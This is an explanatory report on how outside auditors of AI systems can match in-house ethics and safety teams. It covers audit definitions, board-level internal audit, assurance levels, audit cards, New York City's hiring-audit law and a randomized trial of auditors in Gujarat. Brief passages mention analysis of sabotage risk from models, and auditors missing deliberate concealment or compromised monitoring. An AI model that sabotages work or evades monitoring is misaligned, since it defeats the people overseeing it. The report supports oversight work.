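# Independent Auditing of AI Systems: How Outside Auditors Can Match In-House Ethics and Safety Teams

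## What an AI audit is and what in-house teams do

An AI audit is a systematic check of an artificial intelligence system, or of the organisation that builds it, against stated criteria. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own published promises. Company staff who work on ethics, fairness, safety or security do much of this checking, testing products before and after launch. Academics, journalists, specialist firms and government institutes test AI systems from outside. In recent years, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers) have let some of these outsiders examine models before release. Outsiders have less reason to soften bad news, but they also tend to see less of the system and get involved later, so it is unclear when an outside audit can match the in-house team's work.

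### Audits, evaluations and the people who carry them out

Most people associate the word "audit" with accountants, but government economists devised the original "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, 2024). People use both senses in AI, where some mean a compliance check and others mean a targeted test for one kind of harm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes "audit" as a term that people have applied to many different kinds of evaluation.

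*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, verification, assessment and audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) provides a useful example, an imagined company whose photo booths take a picture when a model detects a smile. An evaluation measures something about the system. Staff might run the detector on a thousand labelled photographs and count the smiles it misses. Verification confirms or refutes a specific claim, such as that the company deletes customers' pictures within a day. Assessment covers either activity or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are true or that the product meets a standard. For the booth, the standard might be that the detector misses no more smiles among customers over 60 than among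 customers under 30. An evaluation would supply the two miss rates. The auditor would also have to check that the test photographs resemble real customers, and then conclude whether the booth meets the standard.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* reserves its proposed audits for people with formal access to the system, and requires a definite result, such as a pass or a fail, so that those who rely on the audit can act on it. Hartmann and colleagues count as an audit any empirical study that compares a system's performance with expected behaviour as part of a broader effort at accountability. An academic who spends an afternoon testing the booth with forty volunteers has audited it by Hartmann's definition, but not by the stricter one.

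Auditors also differ in their relation to the company. When the booth company's own staff check the detector, they carry out a first-party audit. Hartmann and colleagues use "second-party" for the developer's contractors, including the big consulting firms, and "third-party" only for people with no contract with the developer, such as researchers, journalists and regulators. Quality managers in other industries use these terms differently. They call the customer the second party, such as a shopping centre that tests the booth before renting it, and a paid certifier can still be a third party.

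Who counts as an external auditor depends on the definition. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, does not regard itself as an auditor. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, treats it as an external auditor because it does not belong to the companies whose models it tests. He adds that a definition based on contracts would make METR an internal auditor, since OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned its work. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who share non-public information with assessors typically do so under bespoke contracts, so a rule that excluded anyone with a contract would leave third parties with little to examine. It is more workable to define a third-party audit as a check against stated criteria by someone independent of the developer and its customers, and to treat the terms of any contract as evidence of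 how independent that person is.

### What in-house teams do

Ethics staff work under names such as responsible AI, trust and safety, and civic integrity. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found them reviewing planned products, asking for better training data, and introducing engineers to fairness toolkits, which show how a model performs for different demographic groups. At the booth company, this team would ask whether the detector works for older customers.

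Safety teams at frontier developers look for rarer and more serious harms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of such developers, describes two stages of in-house work. In capability assessments, the team tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it has, the team does mitigation assessments to determine whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders can complement this work but cannot replace it. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but academics share part of the reasoning. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) say that internal teams have the deepest technical view, while outside researchers can typically examine only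 a model's inputs and outputs. They add that outsiders and ordinary users often observe behaviour that controlled testing misses.

In-house teams' responsibilities can leave gaps between them. Working from public information, Schuett found that OpenAI's Preparedness team dealt only with catastrophic risks and that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council worked mainly to uphold the company's ethical principles. He could not identify a team at any of the leading developers that was responsible for risk as a whole.

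### The 2020 procedure for internal audits

Raji and her co-authors, most of them then at Google, proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit each product during development, against the company's declared principles. They described the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and divided it into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. When they published the procedure, investigators outside the companies tended to audit AI systems after launch, once the harm had begun.

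In scoping, the auditors read the product's requirements and write a review of whom it could affect and how, but barely interact with the system itself. In mapping, they record who built what, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a design could fail. For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues noted that the booth would exclude some autistic customers and people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

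Artifact collection means gathering the paperwork and making the product team write whatever is missing. The two most important documents are the model card, which states how a model was built, what it is for and how it performs for different groups, and the datasheet, which gives similar information about the training data. The booth's detector was trained on CelebA, a public collection of face photographs. CelebA's datasheet showed a rough balance of men and women, but 77.8% of the people were 45 or younger, and 85.8% were in a single skin-tone category.

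In the testing stage, the auditors feed the detector inputs chosen to trigger the suspected failures on their list, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity. In the worked example, the detector performed worse for some under-represented groups, and storing face images raised a privacy problem. In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers agree on remedies. For the booth, these included retraining on more varied photographs and leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer opts in. The company could approve the product after these changes. A second invented client wanted a tool to screen families for child abuse, and the authors thought that audit might end in cancellation.

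Both clients are fictional, so the paper describes what a thorough internal audit would contain but doesn't test whether a company would tolerate one. It also leaves open how a company picks the products to audit and how close to equal the error rates must be. Leadership decides what to do with the auditors' recommendations. Raji and colleagues conceded that internal auditors share an organisational interest with those they audit, and warned that audits could become reputation management.

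### An audit function that reports to the board

One answer to that worry is to change whom the auditors work for. Schuett explains that in corporate governance, "internal audit" refers specifically to a permanent function, separate from senior management, that reports directly to the board of directors on whether the company's risk management works, rather than to any audit by employees. It is usually the third of three lines. At the booth company, the first line is the product team, which builds the detector and is responsible for its risks. The second is the ethics team, which advises and challenges the product team. Internal audit tells the board how far it can trust what the other two report.

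The third line exists because board members outside management work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell board members what they want to hear. Internal auditors could check how a safety team chose its tests, challenge a convenient reading of the results, and receive complaints from staff who fear retaliation. Schuett also listed the drawbacks: the function adds friction, senior management can capture it, and its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices.

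*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which auditors would work at three levels: the model's behaviour, the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response), and governance, meaning who may approve or stop a release. Findings about a model become outdated fastest, because new ways to defeat its safeguards keep appearing. Findings about governance last longer and cost less, but they can be misleading. Equifax, the credit agency that suffered a large data breach in 2017, had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

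Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees, while the outsiders add expertise and credibility. They link the proposal to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they handle systemic risk but doesn't specify who does the work.

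Such a function would be a stronger rival to an outside auditor than an ordinary ethics team, because it can bypass management. But its auditors are still not independent of the company, which pays them. They report to its board, so the public learns only what the company chooses to release.

### What insiders have, and what they may lack

An in-house auditor can examine a model's training data and intermediate versions, which companies often protect as trade secrets, before any customer uses the product. She can ask the engineer at the next desk why a dataset looks odd, and check three months later whether anyone fixed the problem. An outsider who finds after launch that the booth fails older customers can publish the fact, but by then those customers have already had the bad experience.

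In-house teams may lose some of this advantage in practice. Ali and colleagues carried out 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops. Co-workers generally supported the ethics workers' aims, but product managers held the power, and their job was to launch on time. Teams often consulted the ethics workers only at the end, after the model had been trained, and the ethics workers had no authority to require changes. A former ethics worker said that no vice-president would speak up for a team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". A director at another firm said he had never needed the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

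Performance targets made in-house teams' work harder still. Companies rewarded revenue and user numbers, and engineers who saw fairness results asked what score they had to reach, a question with no agreed answer. One intern had to find evidence that a safeguard would save more money than it cost, but he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three managers in three months, and this turnover reduced the institutional memory that insiders are supposed to have.

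For the same study, the researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. One man had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Several interviewees cited the widely reported departure from Google of Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the 2020 audit procedure, as a sign of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds run. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) observes that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, which is part of why the public does not find them credible.

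The sample of twenty-five volunteers is small and self-selected, and the direction of any bias is unclear. Discontented people may have been keener to talk, or the non-disclosure agreements may have kept the most serious cases out of the study. The fieldwork also predates most of the frontier developers' safety frameworks, which are their published rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. Some of these frameworks include promises to pause if safeguards prove inadequate. Schuett doubts that such promises are enough, because a pause would be so costly that the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate.

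### In-house teams in 2025 and 2026

The formal role of these teams grew in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum included them in its description of how safety frameworks operate, and Anthropic paired an internal analysis of sabotage risk from its models with an outside review by METR.

The news in 2026 was mostly about departures and reorganisation. In February, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving while the company merged safety with research, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). An executive in charge of both was to take over the role (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). In August, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness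 team, which assessed the potential for catastrophic risks from the company's models (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, and OpenAI defended its decision, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

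Nearly all of this happened at one company, and two of the episodes are in dispute, so this is weak evidence of an industry-wide trend. Merging safety with research could bring safety staff closer to the models, but it also puts one executive in charge of both building the system and judging it, which the internal audit proposals are meant to avoid.

### Five conditions for a comparable audit

Outside auditors have weaknesses too. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes cases from other industries in which auditors were compromised because the audited company selected or paid them, auditors struggled to get access, or companies ignored the findings. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. These problems, together with the record of in-house teams, suggest five conditions that an outside audit should meet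 to be called comparable to an in-house one.

| Condition | An outside auditor meets it when | At the photo-booth company |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The auditor can examine whatever the conclusion depends on, early enough to matter | The auditor sees the detector before launch, its training photographs and the ethics team's own results |
| Resources | The auditor has the time, staff, money and computing power that the tests require | There are weeks, not an afternoon, to collect faces that the training data lacks |
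| Skill | The auditor understands both the technology and the harm at least as well as the company's staff | One person can test an image model; another knows how facial expression varies between people |
| Independence | Pay, future work and the right to publish do not depend on the findings | The fee is the same whether the booth passes or fails |
| Effect on decisions | Someone with the power to change or stop the product has to respond to the findings | The launch waits until the company has answered the report |

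The in-house team is a demanding benchmark for access, resources and skill, and an outside auditor who falls far short on any of them may miss what the staff would find. It is a poor benchmark for the other two; for example, an auditor with no more power to delay a launch than the ethics workers in Ali's study would match the in-house team without changing anything.

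## Deciding what to audit and against which standard

An auditor with good access, enough money and full independence can still produce a useless report by answering the wrong question. Before testing starts, someone has to decide what the auditor will examine, what she is trying to find out about it, and which results would count as a failure. An in-house team can revise these choices as it works, but an outside auditor usually has a contract and an end date, so a poor choice is harder to fix.

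### A model, a product or a whole company

Suppose a company sells a chatbot. An auditor could test the model, the trained network that produces the text. She could test the product, which adds filters, standing instructions, search tools and monitoring. Or she could examine the company, including the models it uses only internally, the security of its servers and how it decides on releases.

Tests of models are by far the most common. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of responsible AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They also found researchers presenting results about a model as results about a system. One team said it was auditing systems that classify melanoma but measured only properties of the model, such as the share of cancers it caught. Those figures don't show what happens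 once a doctor has to act on the output.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a part, and they describe four ways this can happen. The auditor may test the flagship chatbot but not a riskier internal model. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still enable harm inside an agent that makes many tool calls over a long period. The public product may be well defended while the servers that hold the model's weights are not, so a thief could steal the model and run it without safeguards.

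Davis and colleagues use the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as an example of parts failing in combination. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked the training to counter its errors.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should focus on the company as a whole, examining its systems, computing hardware and governance together. Their argument is persuasive for any claim about a company's overall risk, but such an audit is expensive and few academics could attempt one. A narrower audit is sound if its conclusion is equally narrow. For example, a researcher who tests one version of a chatbot for political bias can report on that version, but should say that her results don't cover the next one.

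### Verifying a claim, checking a rule or searching for problems

An auditor's purpose matters as much as what she audits. If the company says it tested a model for biological risks before release, she can confirm or refute that. If a law or the company's own safety framework sets requirements, she can check them one by one. In an open-ended search, she looks for harms that nobody has written down.

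When an auditor only verifies claims, the company controls what gets audited, since it can limit itself to claims it knows it can prove. A compliance check misses whatever the rule leaves out. An open-ended search can find problems that both would miss, but an empty result is hard to interpret because the auditor may not have looked hard enough. Brundage and colleagues want audits to combine verification of claims with evaluation against policies, regulations and industry practice. At the higher levels of their scale, the auditor may also pursue any area of concern.

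The auditor also has to decide whether to run the tests herself. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, written by people at the auditing firm BABL AI, distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the company runs them and submits evidence. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The paper favors indirect verification because it is cheaper for companies that already have an internal audit team, and because an auditor who runs the tests is less detached when judging them. It also says that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

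I think the more serious drawback for an auditor who wants to match the in-house team is that she is unlikely to find a harm the team never tested for.

 Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures instead of only validating the ones the company picked.

### Turning "our safeguards work" into criteria

Companies often make claims that nobody could refute. For example, a developer might say "our safeguards work" about a chatbot that is supposed to refuse help with cyberattacks. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* defines audit criteria as observable conditions that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from the evidence she can get.

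| What the claim leaves open | A testable criterion |
|---|---|
| Which safeguards, on which system? | The filters on the public chatbot and on the programming interface (API), as customers used them on 1 March |
| Against whom? | Ten testers with security experience, 40 hours each, with no inside knowledge |
| What counts as a failure? | The chatbot supplies working attack code for any of 50 agreed tasks |
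| How often may it fail? | In fewer than 1% of attempts |
| What happens after a failure? | Staff review the account within 24 hours |
| When does the result expire? | When the company changes the model, the filters or the tools |

The failure rate determines how much testing the auditor needs. If the safeguards really failed in 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts would still have a 37% chance of producing no failures (0.99 to the power of 100). With 300 attempts, that chance drops to about 5%. So 100 attempts without a failure are weak evidence that the safeguards meet the criterion, and 300 are fairly strong evidence.

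The average failure rate may be a poor criterion. Attackers learn from each attempt and share what works, so a single reliable trick could matter more. An auditor worried about this might measure how many hours an expert needs to find such a trick.

Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial auditing, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The criteria in the example would be incomplete if they left out the API, and unreliable if two auditors could disagree about what "working" code is. They would not be neutral if the company chose 50 tasks it had already trained its filters to catch.

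### How auditors word their conclusions

Financial auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, an accountant mainly questions managers and checks whether the figures are plausible. She then concludes, in negative form, that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, she also tests records, confirms balances with banks and may attend a stock count. She can then give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. An error is "material" if it could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, and the audit can still miss a well-hidden fraud.

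An auditor who finds problems modifies her opinion. In the chatbot example, she might give a qualified opinion if the safeguards met the criteria everywhere except on the API, and an adverse opinion if they failed throughout. If the company withheld too much information for her to judge, she would disclaim an opinion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes that AI auditors also publish a formal opinion, along with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and the level of assurance. Materiality is harder for AI auditors to judge, however. An accountant can compare an error with the company's profits, but there is no agreed measure of how many successful attacks on a chatbot are material.

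### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues adapted assurance levels to frontier developers. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Their cost estimates are rough, and they call them highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees and does | What may still escape her |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests several versions of one system through an API; reads some internal documents; interviews key staff | Abilities that only skilled elicitation reveals; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
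| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Has grey-box access to key systems; reads decision records; interviews staff across the company; repeats a sample of in-house tests | Problems in areas she did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Has white-box access to all models; monitors continuously; may examine any system or decision | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware |
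| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Works alongside other independent teams; checks hardware and tamper-evident logs; makes unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommend that all frontier AI meet at least AAL-1 and that the leading developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and they suggest governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

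The sample conclusions are stronger at higher levels. At AAL-1, the auditor reports that in three weeks of testing through an API she found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This resembles the accountant's negative wording and is much weaker than saying "the system cannot assist with cyberattacks". At AAL-2, she can state that she reproduced the company's own capability tests and that it followed its release procedure.

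AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level at which an outsider systematically checks the in-house team's work. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call this an audit. Several members of the group work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in demand for this work. Each higher level also requires more access, time and breadth together, which makes it unclear where some audits would fit. For example, an academic who had one model's weights for a month would have deeper access than AAL-2 requires but would know less about the company.

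### Audit cards

Readers can judge a conclusion only if they know how the auditor reached it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary for each audit. A card lists who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Under each heading, the auditors should justify their choices and disclose their assumptions and limitations. A card for the cyberattack finding would show whether the testers had three weeks or three days, and whether the safeguards were on.

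To see how much of this information evaluators already reported, the researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025. On each topic, a report received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how auditors are selected and paid. Only seven reports included any information about access or resources. None included the conditions that would make its findings obsolete, although Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the key assumptions behind them no longer hold.

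These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. The sample also mixes reports by outside evaluators with developers' own documents, some of which may have had no outside auditor to describe. Even so, the pattern makes it harder to compare an outside audit with in-house work, because the two differ most in access and independence. Staufer and colleagues found little pressure to improve, since only two of 21 laws, policies and other governance documents called for reports to disclose the auditor's access and resources. A completed card doesn't prove that its contents are true, and filling it in takes time that small auditing teams may not have.

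### How few audits follow an established standard

The research literature offers little help to an auditor looking for a ready-made standard. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that look beyond the model to how components, systems and their surroundings work together, and included 58. These documents contained more than 28 approaches, including frameworks, scorecards, simulations and plug-ins, and assessed 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust. One audit alone listed 18 qualities.

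At most two of the documents (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an audit instead of applying an existing method, and nearly three-quarters used an internal approach. Davis and colleagues compared this with aerospace, where independent auditors follow a recognised standard and test whole systems for system-level faults. They concluded that most of the AI work resembled evaluation more than formal auditing.

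The review appeared in August 2026, but the researchers ran their database searches in November 2024, so it misses most recent work on frontier developers. Academic databases also under-represent what commercial auditors do. Fewer than 30% of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, while over a third concerned healthcare. The finding is best read as a description of academic auditing up to 2024. (Standards for auditors themselves are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

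### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, fixes a narrow audit question in advance. Employers may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This tool falls below that threshold, but it would have reached 0.8 by selecting four more women.

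Local Law 144 sets no passing score. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) states in its guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that employers need not take any specific action in response to the results. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.3, and comply with the audit requirement, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

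#### What the impact ratio leaves out

The ratio is practical because an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have been good at the job. For the same reason, as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) argues, equal ratios don't show that a tool judges qualifications accurately or treats individuals without bias. For example, a tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.

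The ratio also does not reflect the size of the sample. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 women and 10 of 25 men, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. With the original numbers, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large only about 3% of the time.

Other tests can detect discrimination that the ratio misses. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, uses synthetic profiles with names that suggest different groups. If changing only the name changes the decision, the name caused the difference, whatever the overall selection rates are. The benchmark also compares scores, since a tool can give one group slightly lower scores without changing any decisions.

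For tools that score applicants, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could end up interviewing only men, even if equal shares of men and women scored above the median. Before enforcement began, the paper *Local Law 144* (2023) used theoretical examples to show that New York City's proposed measures for scoring tools could underestimate bias.

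Missing data can matter more than any of this. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how far a ratio could move if every applicant of unknown sex or race belonged to one group. Suppose 50 more people in the example applied without stating their sex, and all were women. If the tool rejected all of them, the women's selection rate would be 60 of 250, or 24%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it selected all of them, the rate would be 110 of 250, or 44%, and the ratio would be 1.10. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios that the researchers could check might be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

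The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can ignore age and disability. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The choice matters if, for example, recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, because the page layout can then create a bias that the tool's scores don't show (*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*). BABL AI's own criteria for the law therefore add a risk assessment and a check that someone at the company is accountable for bias.

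#### What studies and officials found

Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from the law's first 16 months. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Just over half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. One auditor had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. Employers may pool their data, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.

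The small number of reports doesn't prove that employers broke the law, because employers have so much discretion over whether their tools are covered that an outsider can't tell a violation from a legitimate exemption. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem. Employers with poor results also have a reason to decide they are exempt, so the published ratios may look better than is typical. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it failed to define key terms. Job seekers also gained little. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a study the organisation helped to run, says applicants can't be expected to find or use the audits.

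In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas DCWP had found one. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller said that the department struggled most when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, which is when a law that relies on publication most needs an inspector.

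New York City promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the audits would be just as narrow. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law appears too narrow in scope to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. The city has since ordered a broader inquiry through New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

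## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who may publish

Even when an auditor has a clear question and criteria, the company can influence her answer if it chooses her, sets her fee, decides whether to hire her again or controls what she publishes. Each of these powers gives her a different reason to be lenient, and removing one leaves the others in place.

The choice of auditor can bias a report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a company says its chatbot's safeguards fail in fewer than 1% of attacks, and five firms with different methods would measure failure rates of 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.3%, 1.6% and 2.1%. The average is 1.3%, and three of the five firms would reject the claim. A company that knows the firms' methods can hire the first one and truthfully report that an outside audit found a failure rate of 0.6%.

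A low fee buys too little testing, and a fee that depends on the result is close to a bribe. Even when the fee is fixed and fair, the prospect of future work can influence an auditor, especially if the company might also hire the auditor for consulting worth more than the audit. A company that controls the report can delay it until after the launch or remove its most important findings. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

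### The Gujarat experiment

Strong evidence on how to reduce these biases comes from a two-year randomized trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions on three visits a year and reported to the regulator.

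Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened despite strict formal rules. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification.

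The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers had randomly placed 233 of them in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. They made four changes for the first group:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time), enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
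- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

A 20% chance of a repeat visit to each plant is a stronger deterrent when an auditor covers several plants. If an auditor invented the readings at five plants, the chance of a repeat visit to at least one of them would be 67% (1 − 0.8^5).

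Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, and repeat measurements indicated that 29% of audits falsely reported readings as compliant. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and these firms reported more truthfully on plants assigned to them at random than on plants that had hired them.

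The researchers also measured the plants' emissions about six months after the last audits and found that the new system had reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If the readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

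The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which had the most effect, though they have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped in the second year. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient, and without an adequate fee they couldn't afford to do the tests. The new system also cost nearly twice the old market price, and the researchers raised the money themselves, so the trial doesn't show who would pay for a permanent version.

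Gujarat already required auditors to be accredited, limited how long they could work for the same company and set a penalty for false reports. Reformers now propose all three rules for AI auditors. These rules hadn't prevented widespread false reporting in Gujarat, so they may achieve little for AI if companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment and pooled payment could work in much the same way for AI if someone had the authority to run them. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all with the same certification, but far fewer teams can test a frontier model. A random draw from all of them might also send cybersecurity specialists to assess biological risks. The assigning body would have to draw from a short list of qualified teams for each risk, and the company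 could often guess which team it would get.

A flat fee is harder to apply to AI audits. The researchers could price a Gujarat audit because each involved the same three visits and a standard list of pollutants. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ greatly in depth, so a single fee would either underpay thorough auditors or reward those who did the least. A fixed fee for each level would be closer to the Gujarat design.

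Repeat tests would suit some AI findings well. If the company preserved the exact model and filters that the auditor tested, a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests. However, two honest teams may get different results because one is better at elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Paying auditors to agree with the second team could then penalise a more skilful auditor. An opinion about whether a company's managers take safety seriously also cannot be checked against a measurement like a pollution reading.

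Gujarat's regulator could also cut off plants' electricity. An AI company that faces no penalty has less reason to change its behaviour after a truthful report.

### Who could pay

Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor are separate decisions. A government could, for example, assign the auditor and bill the company. The table shows the usual combinations.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the auditor | What could still bias the report |
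|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | Fear of losing the next audit or other business |
| Nobody; the auditor works unpaid | The company, by inviting her | Fear of losing access; too little money for thorough tests |
| A foundation or other donor | The auditor and donor, if the company agrees | The donor's views; fear of losing access |
| A pool that several companies fund | Whoever runs the pool | The companies' influence over the pool |
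| A government that also assigns the auditor | A public agency | Political pressure; officials without the skill to choose well |

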